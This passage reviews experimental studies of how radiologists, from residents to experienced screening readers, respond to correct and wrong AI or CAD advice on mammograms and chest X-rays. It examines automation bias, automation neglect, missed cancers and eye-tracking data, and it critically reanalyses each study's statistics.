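Two studies from 2026 examined radiologists in training, who are less experienced than any of the Milan readers. Neither is a straightforward test of wrong advice on mammograms.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation by researchers at Ankara University, used written cases instead of images. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 fictional cases, each with a patient history and a description of the mammogram or ultrasound findings. Two breast radiologists edited the cases and agreed on the reference answers. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate of cancer risk and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Twenty residents each saw one version of every case and chose a BI-RADS category and a next step, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

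Ten of the residents were early-stage, in their first three years. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had all completed a breast imaging rotation.

| Residents | Right BI-RADS group, correct estimate | Right BI-RADS group, wrong estimate | Right next step, correct estimate | Right next step, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 43 of 75 (57.3%) | 29 of 75 (38.7%) | 58 of 75 (77.3%) | 34 of 75 (45.3%) |
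| Advanced | 66 of 75 (88.0%) | 64 of 75 (85.3%) | 68 of 75 (90.7%) | 67 of 75 (89.3%) |

Among early-stage residents, wrong estimates lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points on the next step and 19 points on the category. The percentage risk may influence the next step more because it bears directly on whether to do a biopsy, whereas the category depends on the described features. Accuracy on the next step could also drop more because they got it right much more often than the category to begin with.

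The Ankara researchers draw a stronger conclusion, that residents judge independently when they score a case but defer to the AI when they decide what to do next. They report that, under wrong estimates, 19.4 per cent of the answers with a correct BI-RADS group still followed the AI to a wrong next step, while only 4.3 per cent of evaluations combined a right next step with a wrong group. These percentages are inconsistent with the study's totals. Under wrong estimates, the residents chose the right next step 101 times and the right BI-RADS group 93 times, so at least eight of the 150 answers, or 5.3 per cent, must have combined a right next step with a wrong group. If 18 answers went the other way, as 19.4 per cent of 93 implies, the number rises to 26. Wrong estimates harmed decisions about the next step more than scoring, but the residents were not better at scoring than at deciding.

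Accuracy fell most in cancer cases. When the estimate for a cancer was too low, early-stage residents chose the right next step in 12 of 25 answers, compared with 23 of 25 when the estimate was correct. Advanced residents chose correctly in 24 of 25 answers even when the estimate was too low. The Cologne results provide little evidence about this kind of error.

The advanced residents' results may overstate their resistance to wrong advice, though. Their accuracy on the next step fell by about one point, while highly experienced breast radiologists in Milan followed wrong advice in more than a quarter of cases. The residents worked from written descriptions, which probably explains much of the difference. Someone had already found the lesion and described its features, so an advanced resident who knew the BI-RADS vocabulary could work out the answer and check the estimate against it, whereas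 someone reading a mammogram has to see the lesion first. The planted errors were also large, which made them easier to spot than Milan's shifts of a single category.

The residents' ratings of the estimates support this reading. On a scale from 1 to 5, advanced residents gave the wrong estimates a median confidence of 1, and early-stage residents gave them 3. The early-stage residents were somewhat suspicious of the estimates but knew too little to act on their suspicion.

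### Why residents changed their ratings

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) used real mammograms. Ten residents in Craiova, Romania, with 3 to 12 months of breast imaging experience, assessed 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later they saw the same images with the output of a commercial AI system, along with their own earlier category and confidence score, and could keep or change either. The researchers planted no errors, so the study can't show how often the residents followed a wrong suggestion.

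The residents changed the BI-RADS category in 216 of 2,230 readings, or 9.7 per cent. Of these changes, 131 moved the reading closer to the category that two expert radiologists had agreed on, and 80 moved it further away. Exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6 to 47.6 per cent. The clearest improvement was in suspicious cases, where the residents gave a category of 4 or 5 to 82.3 per cent of the breasts that the experts had placed in those categories, up from 72.0 per cent.

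For every change, the resident had to choose a reason from a short list. In 79 of the 216 category changes, the AI had pointed out a finding the resident had overlooked. In 70, the resident trusted the AI over their initial judgement, and in the remaining 67 the reason was something else or unclear. By the residents' own account, about a third of the changes came from deference to the AI.

Confidence changed in 19.2 per cent of readings, more often than the category did, and it usually rose. In 325 readings the resident changed only the confidence score, and in 271 of those (83.4 per cent) the resident gave trust in the AI as the reason. That figure probably overstates deference, because it is reasonable to feel surer when a second opinion agrees, and residents who felt surer for that reason had no better option on the list. The researchers add that some of the increase may come from seeing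 the images again, which they could not rule out because no group took a second look without AI.

The residents revised the category in 23.3 per cent of the readings to which they had given the lowest confidence score, compared with 3.6 per cent of those to which they had given the highest. This fits the Ankara result and the low self-ratings of the Cologne beginners.

Residents usually changed their assessments to agree more closely with the AI. When it rated a breast as highly suspicious, they raised their category 63 times and lowered it 3 times. When it found nothing, they lowered their category 67 times and raised it 12 times. If the AI had missed a cancer, this tendency to lower the category would lead a resident to withdraw a correct suspicion.

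## Studies in which experience did not predict who was misled

Two studies found no significant effect of experience. One had 92 radiologists read mammograms with planted errors, and the other had 140 read chest X-rays with a real AI. Neither published a direct comparison of how much wrong advice lowered accuracy among experienced and inexperienced readers, which limits the conclusions they support. Studies in Cologne, Milan and Ankara found that less experienced readers followed wrong advice more often than experienced ones, but their groups were smaller.

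### Eight wrong suggestions and 92 radiologists

Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues recruited radiologists online, about a third from Europe and two thirds from Iran. Each radiologist gave a BI-RADS category to each breast on 15 mammograms, for 2,760 decisions in all. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong, and participants saw a suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Readers were 78 per cent accurate when the suggestions were correct and 28 per cent accurate when they were wrong. This drop of 50 percentage points is between the drops for the moderately and the very experienced readers in Cologne. Readers also made larger mistakes when the planted errors were larger, and their average error was largest on the two breasts where the supposed AI was off by two categories.

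Participants went along with suggestions that were too low more often than with suggestions that were too high. Decisions were too low 73 per cent of the time when the suggestion was too low, and too high 58 per cent of the time when it was too high. Everyone saw the same eight errors, so the difference may be due to the particular breasts in those images. On the tenth mammogram, for instance, a suggestion that was too high had no visible effect on the average answer.

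### An average in which errors cancel out

The researchers report no significant difference in average error between participants with more and less experience of reading mammograms, whether they measured experience by weekly volume or by how recently the participant had last read one. They give no figures for this comparison. In a similar comparison of experience with AI or CAD, participants with little experience had a mean error of 0.05 categories, and those with more had a mean error of 0.06 (P = 0.82).

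These numbers are too small to be the average size of the mistakes. Participants got 36 per cent of decisions wrong, each by at least one category, so the average size across all decisions must be at least 0.36. The means must be signed, with scores that are too high counting as positive and scores that are too low as negative. This fits the overall results, in which participants scored 20 per cent of breasts too high and 16 per cent too low. If each mistake is one category, the signed average is about 0.04.

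A signed average error can't show who followed the wrong suggestions, because the planted errors cancel out. Three suggestions were one category too high and one was two too high, for a total of +5, while three were one category too low and one was two too low, for a total of −5. A reader who copied all eight would average zero on those breasts, the same as a reader who scored each breast correctly.

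The researchers report the results for AI experience and mammography experience in the same sentence, as differences in "the average of human error", so they presumably used the signed measure for both. If so, the result shows only that experienced readers did not tend to give higher or lower scores than the others. A proper test would require the fall in accuracy at each level of experience, but the main text gives it only for all 92 participants together.

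### Who followed and who resisted

The researchers' description of how participants reached their decisions is better evidence that experience made little difference. They sorted decisions into "pathways" by whether the participant had opened the suggestion, whether the suggestion was right, and what the participant then chose.

Just over half of the decisions that were too low came after the participant had opened a suggestion that was too low. These decisions were spread fairly evenly across weekly volumes and across participants who had read mammograms recently or long ago. A third of the decisions that were too high followed a suggestion that was too high, and again the researchers saw no pattern by volume or recency. This is the experiment's most direct support for the view that experience does not predict who is misled, but it comes from a description of diagrams, and the text gives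 neither counts by experience nor a statistical test.

Resistance to wrong suggestions did vary with reading volume. Correct decisions against a wrong suggestion were relatively most common among the least active readers (fewer than five mammograms a week) and the most active (more than 50). These decisions took longer than average, 89 seconds compared with 79.

The most active readers may have resisted because they recognised the errors, which would agree with the Cologne result. The least active readers' resistance is harder to explain. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite earlier research in which novices rejected algorithms because they could not tell when the advice was good, and experts did so because they felt accountable for their own decisions. Luck may also explain it, since a reader who often disagrees with the AI will sometimes reject a wrong suggestion and land on the right category.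 Across the whole experiment, 70 per cent of disagreements with the AI ended in a wrong answer.

About a quarter of the decisions that were too low came from participants who had opened a correct suggestion and then chose a lower category, mostly for breasts that belonged in category 4 or 5. Participants who read at least five mammograms a week made 95 per cent of these decisions, but that figure means little without knowing what share of all participants read that many. The researchers also point out that 96 per cent of these decisions came from people who had not watched the video praising AI. Only one group in seven watched it, so the figure would be about 86 per cent by chance if the groups were equally large.

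Only about 24 people in the experiment read more than 20 mammograms a week. Even fewer read more than 50, so a few individuals could have produced that group's apparent resistance to wrong advice. The experiment mostly compared people who seldom read mammograms with people who read slightly more. In Cologne, too, accuracy under wrong advice differed little between beginners and readers with about a year of mammography experience.

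The equipment may have further reduced the differences between more and less experienced readers, because experience helps less when signs are hard for anyone to see. Participants used their own screens, some with a resolution as low as 960 by 540 pixels, instead of clinical monitors. They could zoom in, but the researchers acknowledge that the set-up may have hidden fine details such as microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer.

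### Explanations and attitudes

The same experiment tested whether explanations or attitudes to AI change how readers respond. In the first part, one group saw only the suggestion, a second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both a heatmap and a bar chart. The chart showed how much features such as a lump's shape, its margin and the woman's age had supposedly contributed to the suggestion. In the second part, everyone had both kinds of explanation. One group watched a video on the strengths of AI, another on its weaknesses, and a third on both, while a fourth watched no video.

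The researchers found no significant difference in error between the groups in either part. If they used the signed average here too, these results are as uninformative as the one on experience. A heatmap could halve the number of wrong suggestions that readers follow, as the Milan heatmaps appeared to, without changing the signed average.

Participants opened the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9 per cent of cases, so it had little chance to help. They opened the heatmap in 83 per cent of the cases where it was available, usually before the suggestion. The researchers think the videos' general messages about AI had less effect than the images and suggestions in front of the reader. That explanation is plausible, but analysing each group's accuracy when the suggestions were wrong would test it much better.

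### A real AI on chest X-rays

The larger study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024), measured how far each answer was from the reference, so errors in opposite directions did not cancel. In it, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients at Stanford University's healthcare system. For each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung, they gave a probability from 0 to 100. The reference was the average probability given by five chest radiologists, each with at least ten years of experience.

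The AI was CheXpert, a model that gave a probability for every finding. All its mistakes were natural rather than planted by the experimenters. Before starting, the readers learned how the model performed and saw examples of its predictions.

Of the radiologists, 107 worked for teleradiology companies, which read images remotely for hospitals. Each read images from 60 patients, 30 with AI and 30 without, and saw no patient twice. The other 33 worked for Vinmec, a Vietnamese hospital group, and read images from the same 60 patients both with and without AI, with at least two weeks between repeat readings.

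To estimate how much the AI helped each radiologist, the researchers subtracted the radiologist's average error with AI from the average error without it. Suppose the experts put the probability of fluid at 90, and a radiologist says 60 alone and 75 with the AI. The error falls from 30 to 15, so the AI has helped by 15 points. A negative result means the AI made the radiologist less accurate.

Each radiologist read X-rays from a limited number of patients, so chance affected each radiologist's result. The researchers therefore moved every estimate towards the group average, moving the least precise estimates the most. After this correction, the AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from 1.3 points of harm to 1.4 points of benefit. Without AI, the radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The AI's effect varied more when they judged whether an X-ray was abnormal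 at all, from 8.9 points of harm to 5.6 points of benefit.

### What experience did and did not predict

Of the 136 radiologists who answered a survey, half had more than six years of experience, 35 specialised in chest imaging and 73 had used AI tools before. None of these characteristics predicted how much a radiologist gained or lost from the AI across all 15 findings.

Familiarity with AI tools appeared to matter for one finding, fluid within the lungs (P = 0.009), but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The study compared three characteristics across 15 findings, which makes 45 comparisons, so about two should pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance.

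The researchers also combined the three characteristics in a statistical model. They fitted it on half of the radiologists, used it to predict who in the other half would benefit, and then swapped the halves. Radiologists with a higher predicted benefit gained 0.07 points on average, and those with a lower predicted benefit gained 0.09. When the researchers split the radiologists by their estimated benefit instead, the upper half gained 0.47 points and the lower half lost 0.36. The AI's effect differed between radiologists, but experience did not predict who would gain.

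The study could still have missed a modest effect of experience. The 95 per cent confidence interval for each of the two predicted groups extends about 0.3 points either way. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the interval for their difference extends about 0.45 points either way, roughly half the 0.83-point gap between the upper and lower halves. These characteristics are therefore unlikely to explain most of the variation, but they could explain some of it.

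Radiologists who made larger errors without AI did not reliably gain more from it either, and the most accurate radiologists generally remained the most accurate when they had it. Yu and colleagues show how easily an analysis can wrongly suggest that weaker radiologists gain more. A radiologist who happens to do badly on the unaided cases will look weak, and an ordinary performance with AI will then look like a large improvement. When the researchers used the same cases to measure both skill and benefit, each extra point of unaided error went with about 0.36 points of extra benefit, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases. This bias affects studies that group readers by measured skill, but not those that group them by years of experience or training grade, as the Cologne study did.

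The study's main weakness as evidence about who is misled is that the researchers tested experience against the AI's average effect, and the AI was usually close to the experts. In about 82 per cent of the roughly 215,000 judgements, the AI's probability was within 20 points of the experts'. If senior readers lost two points less than junior readers in the other 18 per cent, and the groups were otherwise alike, the seniors' average benefit would be only 0.36 points higher. The study could easily have missed a difference of that size.

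If less experienced readers gain more from correct advice and lose more from wrong advice, the two effects offset each other in the average benefit. Experience could therefore give some protection when the AI is wrong even if it does not predict the average benefit. The main analyses examined experience and the AI's errors separately, so they can't show whether it does.

### What the AI's own error predicted

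The size of the AI's error was a much better predictor than anything about the reader. The table shows how the radiologists' average error changed when they had the AI's prediction.

| Distance between the AI's and the experts' probability | Effect on the radiologist's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points better |
| 20 to 40 | 1.5 points worse |
| 40 to 60 | 3.6 points worse |
| 60 to 80 | 6.6 points worse |
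| Over 80 | 16.8 points worse |

These figures include unaided readings, which the Cologne experiment lacked, so they measure harm compared with working alone. The last row rests on only 371 judgements, and its confidence interval runs from about 9 to 24 points of harm. The pattern did not hold for every finding and was reversed for bacterial pneumonia. It was also less clear when the researchers measured how well the radiologists' probabilities separated patients with a finding from those without it.

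The radiologists' error grew by 2.9 points when the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too high, but shrank by 2.7 points when it was 20 to 40 points too low. This is likely because radiologists reading alone often gave probabilities that were too high. For example, if the experts give a probability of 30, the radiologist alone gives 60 and the AI gives 5, a radiologist who moves to 40 reduces the error from 30 points to 10, even though the AI was 25 points too low.

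The study does not show that false reassurance is harmless, because the researchers measured distance from the experts' probability, not the number of diseases missed. The largest underestimates, of 60 to 80 points, appeared to make radiologists worse by 3.6 points, although the confidence interval includes no effect.

The researchers also warn that a real AI makes its errors on particular patients, which makes the effect of the error hard to separate from the effect of the patient. They suggest that later studies set the AI's predictions artificially, as experiments with planted errors do.

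### Too little weight on the AI

The chest X-ray data come from a larger economics experiment whose results also cast doubt on the idea that readers trust AI too much. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a working paper first released in 2023, studied 227 radiologists, some of whom assessed each patient first without AI and then with it. The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, and only 48 per cent of them did better with it.

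The radiologists did not ignore the AI. When they saw its predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18 per cent. To judge whether they moved far enough, Agarwal and colleagues compared them with an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly. Their model uses the logarithm of the odds, which allows separate pieces of evidence to be added together:

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log-odds from the reader's own reading

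For the ideal reader, *b* and *d* are both 1. The economists call it automation bias when *b* is larger than *d* and automation neglect when *b* is smaller. Their best estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so on average the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading.

For example, a radiologist might put the probability of a finding at 25 per cent, or odds of one to three. If the AI's prediction is strong enough to multiply the odds by nine, the new odds should be three to one, or 75 per cent. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would reach only about 40 per cent.

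Underweighting alone could not explain why the AI sometimes made readers worse, because a reader who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the ideal answer. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own, although both are based on the same X-ray. If a shadow has already made the radiologist suspicious, an AI that reacts to the same shadow adds little new evidence, and counting it in full makes the radiologist too sure. Among the models the economists compared, the one with both mistakes fitted the data best.

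The AI helped radiologists when it was confident that a finding was absent, but made them less accurate when its predicted probability was in the uncertain middle range. In about 22 per cent of assessments, the model predicted that radiologists would move in the wrong direction after seeing the AI's output, and their accuracy did fall in those cases.

The same readers can show both automation neglect and automation bias because the two are measured against different standards. The economists tested whether readers gave the AI enough weight across all cases, and in their experiment the AI was usually better than the reader. Experiments with planted errors measure how readers respond when the AI is wrong. A reader who moves only a little towards the AI's answer will still be misled whenever that answer is wrong.

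The mammogram experiment with 92 radiologists shows that readers can often follow wrong advice and still make too little use of the AI overall. Participants got 72 per cent of decisions wrong when the suggestion was wrong, which looks like excessive trust. Over all 30 breasts, however, they were right 64 per cent of the time, while the suggestions were right 73 per cent of the time. Copying every suggestion would therefore have made them more accurate overall, although blind copying would not be appropriate in a clinic.

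The way the AI presents its advice probably also matters. The chest radiologists saw a probability for each finding and 50 worked examples of the AI's output before they began. The mammogram readers saw a single category, with no indication of how certain the supposed AI was. Readers are more likely to doubt a probability of 55 per cent than a "BI-RADS 4". The low weight that Agarwal and colleagues estimated may therefore not apply to systems that show only a category.

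Other experiments have also found that people underuse AI advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, a 2026 paper on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, reports automation neglect both in its own experiment and in the radiologists' data. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people responded too little to an AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and less because they doubted the AI. Their participants were not reading medical images, so the explanation may not apply to radiologists.

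How accurately radiologists judge their own skill may be a better predictor than years in practice. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin, who found that radiologists who judged their skill more accurately gained more from AI. Those who overestimate their skill may reject good advice and those who underestimate it may accept bad advice, so two radiologists with equal experience could respond to the same suggestion in opposite ways.

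## Cancers the computer misses: evidence from CAD and eye tracking

The experiments described so far mostly mixed suggestions that were too high with ones that were too low, and few show much about the error that matters most in screening, a cancer the computer does not flag. Studies that isolate this error give the clearest evidence that wrong advice impairs experienced readers' performance too. In the most recent study, ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience typically recalled 71 per cent of a set of cancers when they read alone, but only 39 per cent when they used an AI that had missed all of them. Researchers had seen signs of the same problem with CAD more than twenty years earlier.

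### Cancers that CAD left unmarked

In the early 2000s, a British trial tested whether CAD could help less qualified staff replace a radiologist as the second reader of a mammogram. Fifty readers assessed 180 mammograms with and without the R2 ImageChecker system, and on average its marks made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examines what readers do when CAD misses a cancer, but the trial included only about 16 such cases.

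They therefore put together a new set of 60 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. CAD had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, put marks only in the wrong places on 11, and left 9 without any marks. Twenty readers from the earlier trial (12 radiologists, seven radiographers trained to read mammograms and one breast clinician) assessed the set with the CAD output. The researchers did not tell them that CAD would now miss two thirds of the cancers, compared with about a third before.

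These readers recalled only 52 per cent of the cancers. Because the rate was so low, the researchers suspected the cancers were unusually hard to see and asked 19 other readers to assess the same films without CAD. That group recalled 68 per cent.

| Cases | Correct decisions with CAD (20 readers) | Correct decisions without CAD (19 other readers) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers that CAD marked correctly | 81% | 90% | −9 points |
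| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% | −13 points |
| 9 cancers without marks | 21% | 46% | −25 points |
| 12 normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% | +5 points |
| 18 normal cases without marks | 94% | 88% | +6 points |

Six senior readers re-examined all 30 cancers, knowing where each one was, and from their answers the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding these six raised everyone's scores, but readers with CAD still did worse on the remaining unmarked cancers. They were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for readers without it.

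The weakness of this comparison is that the two groups were different people, not assigned at random. The CAD group also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, so its members may simply have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Their odds of recalling a cancer were roughly half the other group's when CAD had placed a mark, whether correctly or in the wrong place, and just under a third when it had placed none. General reluctance could explain much of the gap on cancers with marks, but probably not all of the gap on cancers without them.

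Because the system put an average of two marks on each case, most of them false alarms, readers had good reason to find an unmarked film reassuring. In each of the earlier trial's sets of 60, no more than a quarter of the unmarked films showed cancer, compared with 9 of 27 in the new set. The readers were probably applying a rule that was sensible in the first trial but worked less well in the new set. Few seem to have noticed the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful because fewer were distracting.

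Alberdi and colleagues describe two ways that the absence of a CAD mark could lead a reader to miss a cancer. The reader might search the film less carefully, or might notice something ambiguous and decide it was harmless because CAD had not marked it. In the second case, the reader is using CAD to judge whether a spot is cancer, although its designers meant it only to draw attention to spots.

Another early CAD study found a smaller effect in the same direction. According to Patient Care's *mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer*, doctors' detection of cancers that CAD left unmarked fell from 37.4 per cent without CAD to 30.1 per cent with it. Their detection of marked cancers barely changed (82.7 per cent without CAD and 83.1 per cent with it). The seven-point drop is less than a third of the one in the British comparison, which suggests that the difference between the two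 British groups may have exaggerated the harm.

### Stronger readers and harder cancers

The British researchers did not compare readers by experience in 2004, but they later asked whether CAD affects strong and weak readers differently. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the original trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. In that trial, 50 people had each read every mammogram with and without CAD, in random order.

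They scored each reader's skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, using the readings without CAD. Someone who recalls women at random scores 0, and a perfect reader scores 1. The average was 0.57, the score of a reader with 80 per cent sensitivity and 77 per cent specificity. They measured the difficulty of each cancer by the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They then used a statistical model to estimate how CAD changed the chance of a correct recall for each combination of skill and difficulty.

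The results suggested dividing the 50 readers into the six best, who scored at least 0.65, and the other 44. Of the 60 cancers, 15 were difficult, meaning that at least half of the readers had missed them, and 45 were easy. With CAD, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the easy cancers (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six strongest recalled 14.5 points fewer of the difficult ones (3.4 to 25.7).

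Without CAD, the strongest readers recalled 40 per cent of the difficult cancers and the others 29 per cent. A loss of 14.5 points would take the strongest readers to about 26 per cent, so CAD apparently eliminated their advantage on the cases where that advantage was most useful. CAD had correctly marked only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers, compared with 37 of the 45 easy ones. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, in their review of this literature, report the explanation that readers rely on CAD more when they are unsure of their own decision.

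This evidence is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they chose the cut-off points after seeing where CAD seemed to help and hurt. The loss among the strongest readers amounts to about 13 of 89 decisions. When the researchers separated the cancers that CAD had marked correctly from those it had not, they found no significant effect on either group, so they could not show that missing marks caused the loss.

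Luck could also have produced part of this result, a problem Yu and colleagues also found in the chest X-ray data. Povyakalo and colleagues think luck had little influence, because readers' skill scores were not significantly related to their sensitivity (P = 0.08). That is not entirely convincing, because without CAD the six strongest readers had recalled more difficult cancers than the others, and some of that lead may have been luck that would have disappeared in a second session.

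The study also measured skill rather than years of practice, and a long career does not guarantee a high score. It is relevant to experience because it suggests that a computer that misses difficult cancers can do more harm to readers who are able to find them.

### Ten experienced readers in Nottingham

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a breast radiology conference abstract, describes a University of Nottingham study that tested false-negative suggestions with a modern AI. The full paper appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. The same ten readers assessed every case with and without AI, which avoids the main weakness of the 2004 comparison. All ten worked for the NHS Breast Screening Programme, and the middle half had 7 to 25 years' experience.

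The readers first assessed 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they assessed the same cases with Lunit, a commercial AI system that gives suspicious regions a score from 0 to 100. The screen showed a mark on every region that scored 10 or more. Biopsy results or three years of follow-up established which women had cancer. The researchers deliberately chose many cases on which the AI was wrong:

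- 26 cancers that the AI had detected;
- 14 cancers that it had missed;
- 14 normal cases on which it had raised a false alarm;
- 6 normal cases that it had correctly left alone.

On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. A typical reader recalled ten of these women when reading alone and five or six with the AI. This 32-point drop is similar to the 26 points that the simple model estimated for Cologne's most experienced readers, although the Cologne readers had to choose an exact BI-RADS category, which is a different task from deciding whether to recall.

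Sensitivity seems to have fallen for every reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a P value of 0.002 for the fall. For each comparison, the researchers used a paired test of how consistently the readers changed. With only ten readers, the smallest two-sided P value this test can give is 0.002, and only when all ten change in the same direction.

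As in Milan, every reader worked unaided first, so the cause is somewhat uncertain. Practice alone seems unlikely to make ten readers miss almost half of the cancers they had found before, but a general tendency to recall fewer women the second time could explain part of the drop.

### What the eye tracker recorded

The Nottingham team also recorded where the readers looked, using cameras that detected fixations, the short pauses in which the eyes rest on one spot. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it (P = 0.03). On the normal cases with false alarms, a fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 seconds without it. (AuntMinnie lists this second result under the missed cancers, but the researchers' own abstract gives it for the false alarms.)

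These differences are tiny. Cases without any marks took a median of 25 seconds to read, so the lower rate amounts to a difference of less than one fixation per case. Fixations on the false alarms were 0.02 seconds shorter. Taib, quoted in Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, links the lower rate to the missed cancers, saying that "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" led to undetected lesions. That may be true, but losing one fixation would cause a reader to miss a cancer only if that fixation would have landed on it, and an average rate for the whole case cannot show whether it would have.

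AuntMinnie gives a P value of 0.001 for the length of fixations, which is also lower than a two-sided paired test on ten readers can produce. The researchers presumably counted individual readings instead of readers, which makes a small difference look more certain than it is.

Taib also says that the readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. This would be surprising for cases without marks, because a reader cannot know before searching whether an unmarked breast is healthy or contains a cancer the AI missed. If the absence of marks makes readers search less, it should do so in both situations. The study included only six normal cases that the AI had correctly left unmarked, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, so it could easily have missed a difference this small.

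A Dutch eye-tracking study found a clearer shift in where radiologists look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers et al., 2025), 12 radiologists with 4 to 32 years of screening experience (Hall, 2025) read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. When they could see the AI's scores and marks, they spent more time looking at the regions that contained cancer and, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, less on the rest of the breast.

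This shift helped the radiologists tell cancers from normal cases, measured across all possible recall thresholds, but their sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not clearly change. Gommers says in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that a low score probably reassured radiologists and let them move more quickly through clearly normal cases, while a high score made them look again.

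The Dutch and Nottingham results are compatible. Marks draw attention to some areas and away from others, which helps readers find marked cancers but makes them more likely to miss unmarked ones. The Dutch average covers 150 examinations, most of which the AI presumably judged correctly, so it mainly reflects the benefit. The Nottingham set included enough cancers missed by the computer to show the harm. An older experiment, described in Health Imaging's *Missing the mark*, also found that observers with CAD searched images less completely and were more likely to overlook unmarked targets.

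Changes in search may still be the smaller part of the problem. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* points out that finding a cancer involves noticing a suspicious spot and then deciding what it is. In one of its laboratory experiments, participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless lump when the computer's cue was wrong, although the same laboratory has not found this every time. If the Nottingham readers looked at a cancer for as long as before but decided against recalling the woman, the eye tracker would record almost no difference.

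Eye tracking can help separate these possibilities. The Dutch researchers sorted missed cancers into search errors, in which the reader never looks at the lesion; recognition errors, in which the reader looks only briefly; and decision errors, in which the reader looks for longer but dismisses it. Sorting the Nottingham misses in the same way would show whether readers need to search more thoroughly or to trust what they have already seen. A rule that readers must inspect the whole film before they see any marks would do little for a reader who finds the cancer and then dismisses it because the computer did not mark it.

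### Why readers recalled fewer healthy women

The Nottingham readers did better with AI even on the 14 normal cases it wrongly marked. Their median specificity on these cases rose from 21 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it (P = 0.004), which means a typical reader cleared three of the 14 women without AI and five or six with it.

This contradicts the idea that readers follow whatever the computer tells them, since a reader who recalled every marked case would have cleared none of the 14. But readers who ignored the marks would have stayed at 21 per cent, so their own judgement does not explain the improvement either, and something in the second session made them less suspicious.

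The AI's scores probably helped readers clear healthy women. The threshold for a mark was only 10 out of 100, so many of the false alarms may have been weak warnings. One normal mammogram published by AuntMinnie has three AI marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it when they worked unaided, but only two did so with the AI. A reader who was worried about a shadow may well have felt reassured on seeing that the AI gave it 35 out of 100. If so, the readers were following the AI when they correctly cleared healthy women as well as when they missed cancers.

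A general fall in recalls would produce the same pattern. The typical reader's recalls fell from 11 to 8 or 9 among the 14 normal cases, and from 10 to 5 or 6 among the 14 missed cancers. In 2004, the CAD group also recalled fewer women with cancer and fewer without it than the group without CAD. The fall in Nottingham was larger among the cancers, which suggests that the absence of AI marks reduced recalls more than weak marks did, but the difference is uncertain with only 14 cases of each kind.

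Readers do not always dismiss false alarms. In Cologne, beginners were the most likely to follow suggestions that were too high. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008) studied 315 cancers and 861 normal cases from British screening and found that readers were more likely to recall a healthy woman if CAD had marked her mammogram. This does not prove the marks caused the recalls, since a shadow that looks suspicious to the software often looks suspicious to a person too.

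Experienced readers may also find it easier to doubt a mark than the absence of one, because a mark points to a place they can check. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists took a CAD system's false-alarm rate into account when its result was positive, but not when it was negative. After a negative result, the false-alarm rate matters much less than the miss rate, but the miss rate is harder to learn from practice. Further tests on a recalled woman soon show whether the alarm was false, while a missed cancer may not be found until the next screening round or later.

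Readers can also miss cancers by rejecting correct AI warnings. In a test of an AI system on about 115,000 British mammograms, doctors settling disagreements between readers rejected 93 cancers that the AI had correctly identified, according to tportal's *AI otkriva više slučajeva raka dojke od liječnika, no postoji kvaka*, a Croatian news report. The Nottingham readers made the opposite error, trusting the computer too readily when it marked nothing.

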